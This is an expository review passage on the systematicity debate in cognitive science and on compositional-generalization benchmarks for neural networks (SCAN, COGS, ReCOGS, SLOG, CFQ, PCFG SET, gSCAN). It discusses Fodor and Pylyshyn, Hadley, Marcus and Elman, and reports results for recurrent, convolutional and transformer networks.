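A classicist can attribute people's errors to unfamiliar notation or limited attention, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed trouble with nested clauses to limited memory. But then the classical architecture predicts what people do only with further assumptions about performance, and it is hard to see why connectionists should not make such assumptions too.

### Would mere implementation be a defeat?

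Some defenders accepted the side of the dilemma that Smolensky was trying to avoid. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, agree that minds need structured representations and that connectionism is a theory of implementation, but deny that this makes connectionism irrelevant to psychology. Fodor and Pylyshyn's dismissal works only if psychologists can explain thinking without considering the machinery, as a programmer can understand a program without knowing what computer it runs on.

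Chater and Oaksford use speed as one of their counterexamples. Neurons are slow, and by a common estimate the brain has time for only about 100 sequential steps in under a second. One correct way to add two numbers is to repeatedly subtract 1 from the second and add 1 to the first until the second reaches zero. Adding a million to a million this way takes a million steps, yet most people know the answer within a second. The speed of neurons therefore rules out this algorithm, even though it is mathematically correct. Fodor and Pylyshyn had answered that the limit excludes only the absurd idea that brains implement programs the way electronic computers do. Chater and Oaksford reply that even with 10 or 100 times as many steps, the limit would exclude much of what classicists propose, since classical algorithms typically take millions of steps.

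To explain some word errors, a psychologist also has to know how the brain stores words. If words with similar meanings have similar codes, damage to the code for one fruit may produce the name of another, such as "apricot". Codes that scatter each symbol arbitrarily over the hardware would not produce this pattern.

All this makes a strong case that implementation matters, but it doesn't explain systematicity. Chater and Oaksford leave that explanation to the symbolic structures the network implements, as Fodor and Pylyshyn had recommended. Chalmers thinks connectionists could accept this. Behaviourists might once have told cognitive scientists either to ignore conditioning, and be wrong, or to explain it, and merely implement behaviourism. That would have been a false choice because conditioning is only part of psychology, and Chalmers regards compositionality the same way. Perception,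 memory, motor control and judgments of similarity depend on compositionality much less.

### How new were the new sentences?

By the early 1990s, several connectionists had trained networks that could process sentences outside their training sets, and offered these networks as counterexamples to Fodor and Pylyshyn. In *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, Hadley (1992) uses the first version of the scale of weak, quasi- and strong systematicity to assess how new those sentences were.

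In this version, even the strong level requires success only on simple sentences with a word in a position it never had in training, not on embedded clauses. Success on familiar sentence structures counts as weak if every word appeared during training in every position that the test uses.

Hadley argues that children reach the strong level early. In his imagined example, a girl at the zoo asks what an otter is, and her mother points and says "this is an otter". Soon the girl says "this otter is chasing the other one", though she has never heard "otter" used as the subject of a sentence. Hadley also cites experiments by Katz, Baker and Macnamara in which young children understood new nouns in sentences within minutes of learning them.

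The networks fell far short of that standard. Mark St. John and James McClelland had trained one to work out who did what to whom in active and passive sentences built from 10 nouns and 10 verbs. They trained it on 1,750 of the 2,000 possible sentences, and it interpreted 97% of the other 250 correctly. But each word occurs in each of its positions in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. Training could have missed a word in some position only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 test items, which is next to impossible if the selection was random, as Hadley infers it was. So the 97% score establishes only weak systematicity. St. John and McClelland had also specified the output as a series of pairs, each matching a role such as agent or patient with its filler, which supplied some of the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn considered essential.

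Hadley draws the same conclusion about a network that Jeff Elman trained to predict the next word. The first phase of training used 10,000 sentences built from 10 nouns and 12 verbs. These words allow at most 1,320 different simple sentences, so the training sentences probably included every word in every position. Hadley also doubts that training like this could resemble the way children learn language. St. John and McClelland's network needed over 300,000 training steps before it began to master the passive.

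This criticism was the most useful of the period, because connectionists learned from it what to build. In *Strong Systematicity within Connectionism*, Phillips observed that there had been no effective way to learn tensor codes, and proposed a network that combined them with recurrence. Other researchers later reported strong systematicity in small artificial languages.

### Even and odd numbers

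In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the psychologist Gary Marcus builds on a 1998 experiment that reduces the problem to copying. A network receives a binary number, with one input unit per digit, and has to output the same number. It is trained only on even numbers, such as 0010 and 1010, which all end in 0. When given the odd number 1111, the networks answered 1110, whereas a person who has seen the same examples will usually answer 1111.

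The cause is the training algorithm. Backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the activity that reaches it, and the last input unit was always at 0, so the weights leading from it never changed. Training also pushed the last output unit to stay off. Each output unit has its own incoming weights, so training the others to switch on did not train this one to do so. Marcus concluded that such networks lack operations over variables. A person can represent the task as "output = *x*", a rule that applies to any value of *x*, including values that never occurred in training, whereas these networks learn about particular units.

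Marcus complains in the book's preface that audiences took such arguments as an attack on all of connectionism, even though he repeatedly stressed that they did not apply to more sophisticated networks. He was criticizing networks that lack operations over variables, and a network that implements those operations would fit his theory.

In his 1998 reply, *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, Elman accepts that networks "cannot generalize outside the training space" in this sense and sees nothing wrong with it. Kittens that grow up without seeing horizontal stripes fail to develop neurons that respond to them, and adult Japanese speakers have trouble telling *r* from *l*. Elman considers an input unit that never varies a similar case, because the learner has had no chance to perceive the feature it represents. Marcus's examples also depend on giving each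 item its own unit. If items are coded by shared features, a new item consists mostly of familiar features.

The comparison with kittens is not very convincing, because the network was trained on plenty of 1s, just not in the last place, and it failed to apply there what it had learned in the other places. However, its answer fitted the training data, since "copy the first three digits and write 0" is right for every even number. Treating "jump" as an exception fits SCAN's training data in the same way.

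Elman thinks it matters more whether a network can use a word in a position where it has never seen it. To test this, Elman trained a network to predict the next word in a language of 1,030 possible sentences, some so rare that a sample would need about half a million sentences to include them all. One training set of 1,000 sentences never used "boy" as an object. After 1,000 and 5,000 training steps, the network's predictions followed the statistics of this set, giving "boy" little chance of coming after "the girl talks to". After 10,000 steps, it treated "boy" as a possible continuation.

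This happened because "boy" had shared contexts with other words for people. Words for people, including "boy", were the only subjects of verbs such as "give" and were never subjects of "terrify", which took animal subjects in this language. The network came to represent "boy" much like "girl" and "Bob", so what it had learned about those words as objects carried over to "boy". Elman adds that this depends on frequency. If "boy" is common everywhere except in one position, the network tends to treat its absence there as a fact about the language, as English speakers do when they accept "she melted the ice" but not "she disappeared the ice".

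This comes close to what Hadley asked for, although predicting that a word may occur is easier than understanding a sentence that contains it. It also took thousands of training steps, while the child at the zoo needed to see only one otter. And it would not help the copying network, because the last digit never varied in training, so the network could not learn that it resembled the others. A network that reads digits one at a time through the same weights would have practised copying 1s at every earlier position, so at least part of Marcus's result depends on how the network is designed and how its inputs are coded.

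## What did the SCAN experiments show?

The networks that Hadley, Marcus and Elman argued about had tiny vocabularies and few units. Twenty years later, much larger recurrent networks dominated machine translation, where most sentences are new to the system. In *Still Not Systematic After All These Years*, the first version of their 2018 paper, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested whether these newer networks were systematic. Their networks had at most 400 units per layer and were mostly trained only on SCAN, so the results describe small recurrent networks of that time, not today's language models.

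### A language of 20,910 commands

SCAN commands use 13 words: "walk", "look", "run", "jump", "turn", "left", "right", "opposite", "around", "twice", "thrice", "and" and "after". The answers use six actions: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right). In the table, *u* is "walk", "look", "run" or "jump", and *x* and *y* are phrases.

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| *u* left | LTURN *u* |
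| *u* opposite left | LTURN LTURN *u* |
| *u* around left | LTURN *u* LTURN *u* LTURN *u* LTURN *u* |
| *x* twice | *x* *x* |
| *x* thrice | *x* *x* *x* |
| *x* and *y* | *x* *y* |
| *x* after *y* | *y* *x* |

The rules for "right" are the same, with RTURN in place of LTURN. "Turn" adds no action of its own, so "turn around left" is LTURN four times.

These rules translate "jump left twice after walk opposite right" as follows:

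1. "After" reverses the order, so "walk opposite right" comes first and "jump left twice" second.
2. "Walk opposite right" becomes RTURN RTURN WALK.
3. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "twice" repeats it: LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.
4. The whole answer is RTURN RTURN WALK LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.

The SCAN grammar generates 20,910 commands. Five verbs, two directions and three manners (plain, "opposite" and "around") make 30 phrases, and the four verbs that can stand alone bring the total to 34. Each can occur once, twice or thrice, which makes 102. A command is either one of these phrases or two of them joined by "and" or "after", which gives 102 + 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,910.

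Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs in every experiment, training each one five times from different starting weights. The best design overall was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network with gates that learn what to keep in its running summary and what to discard. For each experiment, they also reported the score of the design that did best in it. Because they tried so many designs, a low best score is strong evidence that networks of this kind failed, while a high one may be partly due to luck.

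### New commands and longer answers

The best network got 99.8% of the test commands right when a random 80% of all commands were used for training and the rest for testing. The best overall design scored about 5% after training on 1% of the commands, 54% with 2%, and 93% with 4%, or roughly 840 commands. Lake and Baroni considered this an important positive result, even though most of the test commands were made of fragments that had appeared in training.

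In the length split, networks were trained on the 16,990 commands that take up to 22 actions and tested on the 3,920 that take 24 to 48. (No command takes exactly 23.) The best network got 20.8% of the test commands right, and the best all-round design got 13.8%. The all-round design succeeded almost entirely on the shortest action sequences in the test set, and only when the command had eight or nine words. In training, only commands of that length had required 20 or more actions.

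The networks might have failed simply because they stopped too early, so Lake and Baroni forced them to continue until the answer had the right number of actions. The best network's score rose to 60.2%, but the all-round design reached only 23.6%. Stopping too early was therefore a large part of the problem for the best network but a small part for the all-round design.

The length split also tests new combinations of words. "Jump around left thrice" takes 24 actions by itself, so no phrase of this form can occur in training, whichever verb it uses. Under SCAN's grammar, such phrases appear in 3,144 of the 3,920 test commands, or about 80%. In most of the test, the network therefore had to combine "around" and "thrice" for these verbs for the first time, while also producing a longer answer than before. Long answers have remained difficult, and *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization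 with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports that accuracy on this split declined beyond 24 to 26 actions, even with a training method that beat ordinary fine-tuning.

### Why "turn left" worked and "jump" did not

In the experiment closest to Fodor's idea of systematicity, the networks saw "jump" only by itself in training and were then tested on 7,706 longer commands containing it. To make sure the networks learned the word, Lake and Baroni made it about 10% of all training presentations. The best design scored 1.2%. In a typical run, the all-round design got only two commands right, "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice". Both only required the network to produce JUMP and then follow a familiar command.

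The same experiment with "turn left" gave a best score of 90.3%. The network did better because it still practiced producing LTURN in longer sequences, even though its training data never included "turn left" in a longer command. For example, "walk left and jump left" becomes LTURN WALK LTURN JUMP. In the "jump" experiment, JUMP occurs in only one training output, where it is the whole answer, so the network got no practice at using it in longer sequences.

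The network's internal vectors reflected this. Lake and Baroni compared the vectors that the encoder produced for different commands by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The closest command to "run" was "look", at 0.73, while the closest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. Elman's network had learned to use "boy" in a new position because "boy" shared contexts with similar words, but "jump" shared almost no contexts with other commands.

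The network mostly succeeded with "turn left", but its errors looked strange. In one typical run it made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It failed on "jump right and turn left" even though it got "jump right and turn left twice" right. A person who had learned the rules probably wouldn't make that mistake.

### What a gradual improvement means

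Lake and Baroni added a few longer commands with "jump" to the training set to give the networks some evidence that it was an ordinary verb. Accuracy on the remaining longer "jump" commands was 4.1% with four added, 15.3% with eight, 70.2% with 16 and 89.9% with 32.

A learner that has the rule "do *x* twice by doing *x* and then *x* again" only needs to learn that "jump" can be an *x*. It should then be able to carry out every command that combines "jump" with "twice", and likewise for the other rules. Accuracy should therefore rise suddenly from near 0% to near 100%. Lake and Baroni took the gradual rise they saw as a sign that the network was instead generalizing from each example to similar commands.

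This is suggestive, but a learner that has the rule could also produce a gradual curve. It could slowly become more confident that "jump" falls under the rule, and averaging five runs would smooth out any sudden leaps. The curve also depended on the training procedure. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiments but held out a tenth of the training commands to decide when to stop training. One of its recurrent networks scored 12.5% with no added commands, 58.2% with one and 98.3% with 16. This is still not a sudden leap to perfect accuracy, but it is much closer to one.

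### Recombining familiar words

The trouble with "jump" may come more from learning a new word from little evidence than from combining words. In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) avoided this problem by using only words that the network already knew well. They trained the best overall design from the original study without certain combinations involving "right", but kept the matching ones with "left".

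| Missing from training | Examples still in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "jump around right" | "jump around left", "walk around right" | 98.43% |
| any verb + "right" | "jump left", "walk around right" | 23.49% |
| any verb + "opposite right" | "jump opposite left", "walk right" | 47.62% |
| any verb + "around right" | "jump around left", "walk right" | 2.46% |

The network could put a familiar verb into "___ around right" after seeing other verbs there, but it almost never inferred the meaning of "around right" from "around left" and the many other uses of "right". Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the network also did badly on "jump right", which is shorter than the commands with "around right" that it had learned. Some failures were odd in the same way as those with "turn left". For example, the network correctly carried out "jump right after walk around right" but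 turned left at one of the four turns when given "walk around right" alone.

Adding examples with just one verb fixed most of this failure. When Loula and colleagues put the roughly 1,100 commands with "look around right" back into training, the network became almost perfect on "jump around right". Accuracy was about 70% with only 64 of these commands and peaked with 512. They concluded that the network was learning about particular cases from accumulated examples instead of forming a general rule. This result supports that conclusion more strongly than the curve for "jump" does, because the training data already included every word in many combinations and ample evidence that "left" and "right" behave alike.

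### Other network designs

Convolutional networks, which process a sequence through sliding windows of a few neighbouring items, did much better. Dessì and Baroni (2019) tested about 2,500 configurations in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, and the best averaged 69.2% on "jump". In *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021) later tested a standard transformer. The table gives the best average score on each split.

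| Network | Random | "Jump" | "Around right" | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (Lake and Baroni; Loula and colleagues) | 99.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 20.8% |
| Convolutional (Dessì and Baroni) | 100% | 69.2% | 56.7% | near 0% |
| Transformer (Chaabouni and colleagues) | 100% | 3.4% | 97.6% | about 10% |

No design does best on every test, and the transformer nearly solves "around right" but fails on "jump". The scores don't rise and fall together, as they should if systematicity were a single ability that a network either had or lacked. They seem to reflect several separate skills, such as learning a new word from one example, combining two known modifiers and keeping track of position in a long answer. The convolutional network, for example, fails on long answers because it learned a separate code for each position in the sequence, and these codes did not extend past the lengths in training.

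The convolutional network's errors were spread fairly evenly across words. It could translate "jump left after walk" but not "jump left after run", although "walk" and "run" behave identically in SCAN. Dessì and Baroni had first guessed that the network had learned some rules and missed others, perhaps "twice" but not "thrice", but in that case its errors should have clustered around particular words. Its score of 69.2% therefore did not mean that it had learned about two-thirds of the rules.

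Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, took this to mean that networks can be productive without systematic rules. As further evidence, the review describes a recurrent network that chose between singular and plural verbs in nonsense sentences. In Italian, it chose correctly 85.5% of the time, compared with 88.4% for people. That network was never tested on SCAN, so the comparison is indirect, but its accuracy makes it harder to treat failure on "jump" as proof that networks of the time had learned nothing about grammar.

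*Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) notes that specialized methods had already solved both the "jump" and "around right" splits. The original "jump" split has stayed hard for some ordinary networks, and small two-layer transformers scored zero on it in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026).

### Do people pass the test?

Lake and Baroni suspected that people would find the "jump" test easy, but their original study had no human participants. Lake, Linzen and Baroni checked this in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (2019), with 30 people and a small language of invented words whose meanings were sequences of coloured circles. For example, "dax" might mean a red circle and "dax fep" three red circles. Participants saw one word, "zup", only by itself, and then had to interpret new instructions that all contained it.

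People who passed the attention checks and completed the study phase got 84.3% of these instructions right when learning one function word at a time, from two examples each. On instructions that combined several functions, they scored 76.0%. Recurrent networks trained on the same 14 examples never exceeded 2.5%. With no one excluded, people still averaged 72.0% on single functions.

The comparison is unequal because the networks started from random weights, while the adults had used language for decades. Still, the adults' results show that the task gives enough information to solve it. People's mistakes also had a pattern, unlike the convolutional network's. About a quarter of them came from assuming that each word stood for exactly one circle, which is wrong here but a sensible first guess about a new language.

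### Can a network pass without composing anything?

Bastings and colleagues objected that SCAN was too easy because a network can translate a command phrase by phrase, moving along the input and counting repetitions, without remembering what it has already produced. They tested this by removing the connections that feed each output symbol back into the network. Without them, the networks still scored 100% on the random split. On the "turn left" split, one of the three types of network fell from 83.8% to 57.6%, but the other two improved, one of them from 59.1% to 90.8%.

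As a harder alternative, they proposed NACS, the reverse of SCAN, in which the network receives the actions and has to produce a command. Any command that yields those actions is correct, and there can be several. For example, WALK JUMP is both "walk and jump" and "jump after walk", so the network has to choose between "and" and "after" based on the word it started with. For the network type that had improved most, the intact version scored 99.8% on the random split of NACS and the damaged version 51.2%. On the "turn left" split they scored 55.9% and 16.9%, and on the "jump" split neither got anything right.

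This is a good reason not to read too much into a high SCAN score. It is a much weaker reason to dismiss a low one, because the damaged networks also failed on SCAN's "jump" split, scoring at most 2.7%. Bastings and colleagues also overstate how useless these networks are. In a small English-to-French translation experiment, cutting the connections lowered the BLEU score only from 32.1 to 30.2. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale up to 100.

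### Does this explain why networks need so much data?

The results for "jump" fit Lake and Baroni's conjecture that networks need so much data partly because they lack systematicity. A network that needs dozens of examples to use one new verb properly would need a great many to learn a language with tens of thousands of words.

To test whether the generalization problem extended beyond SCAN, Lake and Baroni trained a network on 10,000 short English sentences with French translations, plus 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" ("je suis daxiste"). The network then translated eight new sentences containing "daxy", such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy", but got only "he is daxy" right. It got all eight right when the adjective was "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions during training.

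This result did not hold up well. With the improved training procedure, a network in the study by Bastings and colleagues translated 70.8% of the "daxy" sentences correctly, compared with 62.5% for "tired". The new word's large disadvantage had disappeared, although eight sentences are too few to show that it was easier than "tired".

Chaabouni and colleagues provide a better test of the conjecture. They modified a transformer to favor nearby words and to control how much attention contributes, which raised its score on "jump" from 3.4% to 43.0%. If better recombination reduces the need for data, the modified network should have an advantage in translation mainly where data are scarce. The results roughly fit this prediction. On a standard German-to-English task, the two networks scored almost the same, at 34.64 and 34.66 BLEU. On translation between English and Nepali or Sinhala, with little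 training data, the modified network scored 3.6% to 13.1% higher than the original, although both scores were very low (English to Nepali went from 4.43 to 5.01).

A third experiment used about 1.5 million pairs of English and French sentences but left out certain combinations. For example, "response" appeared only with "specific", which follows the noun in French, and the test paired "response" with "new", which comes before the noun. The modified network produced the right adjective and noun 14% more often, in relative terms. So recombination can help with combinations that are missing even from a large dataset.

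These gains are consistent with the conjecture but don't prove it, since a preference for nearby words could help translation for other reasons. Other modifications also improved the "jump" score but made German-to-English translation slightly worse. The "jump" score also depends on more than the amount of training data. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2022) showed that standard networks scored close to 100% when the training set contained more verbs, even though it was no larger.

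## What did COGS and later benchmarks add?

SCAN has 13 words and no nouns, so a network could master it and still fail on English. Kim and Linzen built COGS to bring the test closer to a real language. Its sentences come from an artificial grammar with 403 common nouns, 100 names and 113 verbs. The sentence types in this grammar account for 70–80% of the sentences in five collections of real English.

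### Turning sentences into formulas

In COGS, a network receives a sentence and has to produce its logical form, a formula that spells out who did what. "A cat smiled" becomes

`cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1)`

The numbers are word positions, counted from zero. So x_1 is a cat, x_2 is an event of smiling, and the cat is the agent (the doer) of that event. An action's theme is whatever the action affects. Nouns with "the" get an asterisk and go at the front of the formula.

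The 24,155 training examples leave 21 deliberate gaps, each tested with 1,000 sentences. Eighteen are lexical. Some put a noun in a new role, like the hedgehog that moves from subject to object. Others put a verb in a new pattern, such as testing "The giraffe baked a cake" after training on "Emily baked". A few pair a familiar subject with a verb that gives it a different role. For example, the cobra is an agent in "The cobra helped a dog" but a theme in "The cobra froze". The three structural gaps are phrases like "on the table" attached to subjects, deeper nesting of such phrases, and deeper nesting of clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that...").

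When a gap between the training and test sets depends on a particular word, the training set contains only one example of that word. Kim and Linzen also tried a version with 100 examples.

| Network | Ordinary test | Gaps | Gaps, 100 examples per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 35% (± 6) | 63% |
| Recurrent, reading forwards | 99% | 32% (± 6) | 54% |
| Recurrent, reading both ways | 99% | 16% (± 8) | 50% |

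The figures after ± are standard deviations, in percentage points, across five runs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. A transformer almost five times as large did worse on average (20%) and varied more (± 26). Chalmers had said that connectionists still needed to explain how networks reliably become systematic. The networks tested on COGS did not reliably become systematic, since the same design trained on the same data could do well in one run and badly in the next.

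Exact-match scoring made the networks look somewhat worse than they were. About 12% of the transformer's errors were malformed formulas, such as one for "Paula packed" that lacked only the last parenthesis. The recurrent networks often got the structure right but one word wrong, as when they turned "A balloon was blessed" into a formula about inflating a balloon.

### A lexical and a structural item

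"The baby liked the hedgehog" is a lexical item. The correct answer is

`*baby(x_1); *hedgehog(x_4); like.agent(x_2, x_1) AND like.theme(x_2, x_4)`

"The baby liked the cake" would have the same formula with "cake" in place of "hedgehog", and training contains many sentences of this form. The network only has to put a new noun in a familiar slot. The transformer got 31% of these items right, compared with 87% in the opposite direction, when a noun known only as an object became a subject.

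For the structural item "The cake on the table burned", the nearest thing in training is a sentence like "Noah ate the cake on the plate":

`*cake(x_3); *plate(x_6); eat.agent(x_1, Noah) AND eat.theme(x_1, x_3) AND cake.nmod.on(x_3, x_6)`

The last term means that the cake is on the plate. The formula for the test sentence starts with `*cake(x_1)` and `*table(x_4)`. The "on" term, `cake.nmod.on(x_1, x_4)`, comes next, before the verb's term, `burn.theme(x_5, x_1)`.

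No formula in training has this shape, because the "on" term always follows the verb's terms in those formulas. The noun next to the verb is "table", but it was the cake that burned. All three networks scored 0% on this gap. They also scored 0% on deeper clauses and at most 2% on deeper phrases. Giving them 100 examples per word helped only with the lexical gaps.

The same difference persisted in stronger systems. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues, 2022) compared the sequence-to-sequence models that researchers had since tried on COGS. The newer ones scored 92% to 100% on the 16 easiest lexical gaps, but all scored 0% on modified subjects. One of them was BART, a transformer already trained on a large amount of English text. Given "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", it produced a formula in which the baby screamed the tray,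 apparently following the familiar order of subject, verb and object. Overall averages can be high despite this weakness, since a model with full marks on the 18 lexical gaps and none on the structural ones would score 86%.

Two systems with composition built in did far better, at 98% and 99% overall. In one, the AM parser, a neural network assigns each word a fragment of meaning and predicts which fragments belong together, and fixed rules then join them. Weißenhorn and colleagues concluded that compositional generalization requires parsers of this kind. Their results show that built-in structure is enough for COGS, but a comparison of the models available in 2022 can't rule out other approaches. The AM parser scored only 41% on deeply nested phrases until the researchers gave it information about the distance between words, which let it learn that a phrase in COGS always describes the noun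 just before it.

### Does the notation cause the failures?

Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) argue in *ReCOGS* that many of the failures come from arbitrary details of the notation COGS uses to write down meanings. One such detail explains why networks did worse on names than on common nouns, even though names have simpler formulas. COGS writes x_3 as three separate symbols, "x", "_" and "3". In training, "x" follows a comma 44,846 times, while the most common name, "Emma", follows one only 4,279 times. A network therefore learns to predict "x" after a comma even where a name belongs. Deleting every "x" and "_" leaves the meaning unchanged, but it raised a transformer's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.1% on sentences whose object was a name that had appeared in training only by itself.

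Deep nesting had a similar problem. Deeper sentences are longer, so their formulas contain position numbers that the network has never had to produce. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end and renumbered the words, which made the examples longer but not deeper. Their networks then far surpassed the best published results on nested clauses and nested phrases. This fits Kim and Linzen's analysis, in which 90.3% of the wrong answers on nesting ended too early. Much of the apparent difficulty with new structure was difficulty with length, as in SCAN's length split.

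Failures on modified subjects were harder to fix. In training, phrases like "on the plate" always come late in the sentence, so they appear only with fairly high position numbers. Wu and colleagues tried several additions to the training data to break this link.

| Addition to the training data | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Some objects moved to the front ("The box in the tent Emma was lent") | 8.1% | 18.6% |
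| The same, plus "um" inserted at random | 8.7% | 20.5% |
| New modifiers, on subjects too ("A leaf painting the spaceship froze") | 54.9% | 24.7% |
| The same new modifiers, with the label already used for "on the table" | 88.7% | 82.7% |

The large gains at the bottom are less impressive than they look, because "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" has a modified subject, the structure the test was supposed to withhold. The additions of moved objects and "um" are better evidence. They show that the numbering matters, but about four-fifths of the answers were still wrong.

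Wu and colleagues also question whether this gap is a fair test. A learner who has only seen modified objects might reasonably conclude that subjects can't have modifiers, since real languages treat subjects and objects differently. Kim and Linzen had raised a related doubt. In a collection of speech to children, they found 13 sentences with a modified subject and over 100 with a modified object, so children get a little evidence that subjects can have modifiers, which the networks lacked. Nobody had tested whether people would generalize to modified subjects without such evidence.

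These experiments led to a revised benchmark, ReCOGS. It numbers the variables randomly and accepts any answer that matches the correct one after consistent renumbering, regardless of the order of the terms. The training set includes the longer joined examples and the sentences with moved objects or "um"s. Networks now got some items right in every category, but on modified subjects the recurrent network averaged 13.4% and the transformer 4.5%.

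The random numbers also made the task harder. Both networks improved considerably when Wu and colleagues restored the original numbering. In the original COGS, a network could get a variable right from the word's position without tracking which noun was which, so the notation hid some failures as well as causing others.

The low scores from 2020 also depended on the training procedure. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer for a long, fixed period because earlier work had found that stopping early hurts performance. The transformer scored 81.3% on the unmodified benchmark, but it still got 0% on modified subjects, 0.4% on deeper clauses and 8.4% on deeper phrases.

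### A wider range of structures

The three structural gaps in COGS cover only a small part of English grammar. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) added 17 more, again with 1,000 test sentences each. According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), six of the new gaps vary the depth of nesting, four move a modifier from the object to the subject, and six involve questions with words like "who" and "what". The last concerns relative clauses and the difference between phrases like "the cat that saw Emma" and "the cat that Emma saw".

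The AM parser fell from 98% on COGS to 70.8% on SLOG, so its built-in rules did not carry over to every new structure. Extending it also takes work, because someone has to design new operations by hand for each new phenomenon. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) reports a nearby SLOG score of 67.3% for a system that learns all its rules of composition from data.

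### Measuring how new a combination is

COGS relies on its designers to choose the gaps. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) instead calculate how far the combinations in a test differ from those in training. Their dataset, CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), pairs 239,357 English questions, many about films, with database queries. If training includes "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", the test might include "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". The test uses the same parts equally often, but in new combinations.

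Keysers and colleagues call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. In CFQ, the atoms are the rules that generated each question and its query, and the compounds are groups of rules applied together. Let *p* be the share of a given atom or compound in the training set and *q* its share in the test set. The overlap between the two sets is

C_α = Σ *p*^α *q*^(1−α)

summed over all the atoms or all the compounds. It is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the sets have nothing in common. The two divergence measures are

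atom divergence = 1 − C_0.5

compound divergence = 1 − C_0.1

The atom measure uses α = 0.5, so it penalizes any mismatch in frequency between training and test. The compound measure uses α = 0.1 so that it depends mostly on whether a combination occurs in training at all, because a learner who has seen a combination even a few times is not facing something new. For example, if one item makes up 90% of training and 10% of the test, and another item the reverse, the divergence is 0.40 with α = 0.5 but only 0.15 with α = 0.1.

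An algorithm then builds the training and test sets one example at a time, keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02 while making compound divergence as high as possible, about 0.7 for CFQ. The three networks that Keysers and colleagues trained scored 97% to 99% on a random split and 15% to 19% on these maximum-divergence splits. On SCAN, the same method lowered scores from almost 100% to between 1% and 6%.

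Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in scores between splits, compared with 11% to 22% for differences in length. This is good evidence that new combinations themselves lower accuracy. A common error was to leave out part of the question, such as "female" in "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", where M3 stands for a name.

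Kim and Linzen object that a split made this way need not correspond to any linguistic distinction. A low score on one of the COGS gaps identifies a construction that the network has failed to learn, whereas a low score on CFQ shows only that unfamiliar combinations are hard. The method also counts combinations of rules, not their effects, so it doesn't exclude composition equivalence.

### Five tests of one network

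Hupkes and colleagues doubt that any single score can capture compositionality. They use an artificial task, PCFG SET, in which the input is a series of operations on strings of letters. For example, "append swap F G H , repeat I J" means: swap the first and last letters of F G H, repeat I J, and join the results. The answer is H G F I J I J. They trained a recurrent network, a convolutional network and a transformer, and examined each in five ways:

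- **Systematicity:** training leaves out four pairs of adjacent operations, such as "swap repeat", and the test consists of inputs that contain them.
- **Productivity:** training inputs have up to eight operations, and test inputs have nine or more.
- **Substitutivity:** some operations get a synonym, and the network should give the same answer whichever name appears, even if the answer is wrong.
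- **Localism:** the network first works out the innermost operation, its answer replaces that part of the input, and so on outwards. The final result should match its answer to the whole input at once.
- **Overgeneralization:** the training data contain exceptions, and the score reflects how readily the network applies the general rule to them anyway, as children do when they say "goed".

| Test | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
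|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Systematicity | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Productivity | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| Substitutivity, synonyms equally common | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Substitutivity, synonym seen only in the simplest inputs | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Localism | 46% | 59% | 54% |
| Overgeneralization | 68% | 79% | 88% |

The transformer solved 92% of the ordinary test set, but on the localism test its answer in one go matched its step-by-step answer only 54% of the time. It had probably not learned to apply the innermost operation first, as the grammar specifies. It may treat frequent pairs of operations as single units, which would also explain why it did worse on pairs that were absent from training. However, some of the mismatch may be due to unfamiliar input, because the intermediate results can be longer than five letters and the training inputs contained no strings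 that long.

### Commands in a world, and goals without commands

In all these tasks, the input text alone determines the answer. gSCAN, which Laura Ruis and colleagues published in 2020, gives the network a command and a small grid world, and the network has to produce the actions that carry out the command there. The same command can therefore require different actions, depending on where the target is. This isolates grounding, the ability to connect phrases to the things they describe.

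Qi and colleagues wanted a task in which the network has to find the right combination of actions itself, and in which the actions affect one another. They argued in September 2026 that all of these benchmarks leave out this important element. The command "jump twice after walk" already specifies the actions and their order, so the network only has to interpret it. In gSCAN, the route is usually obvious once the network has found the target.

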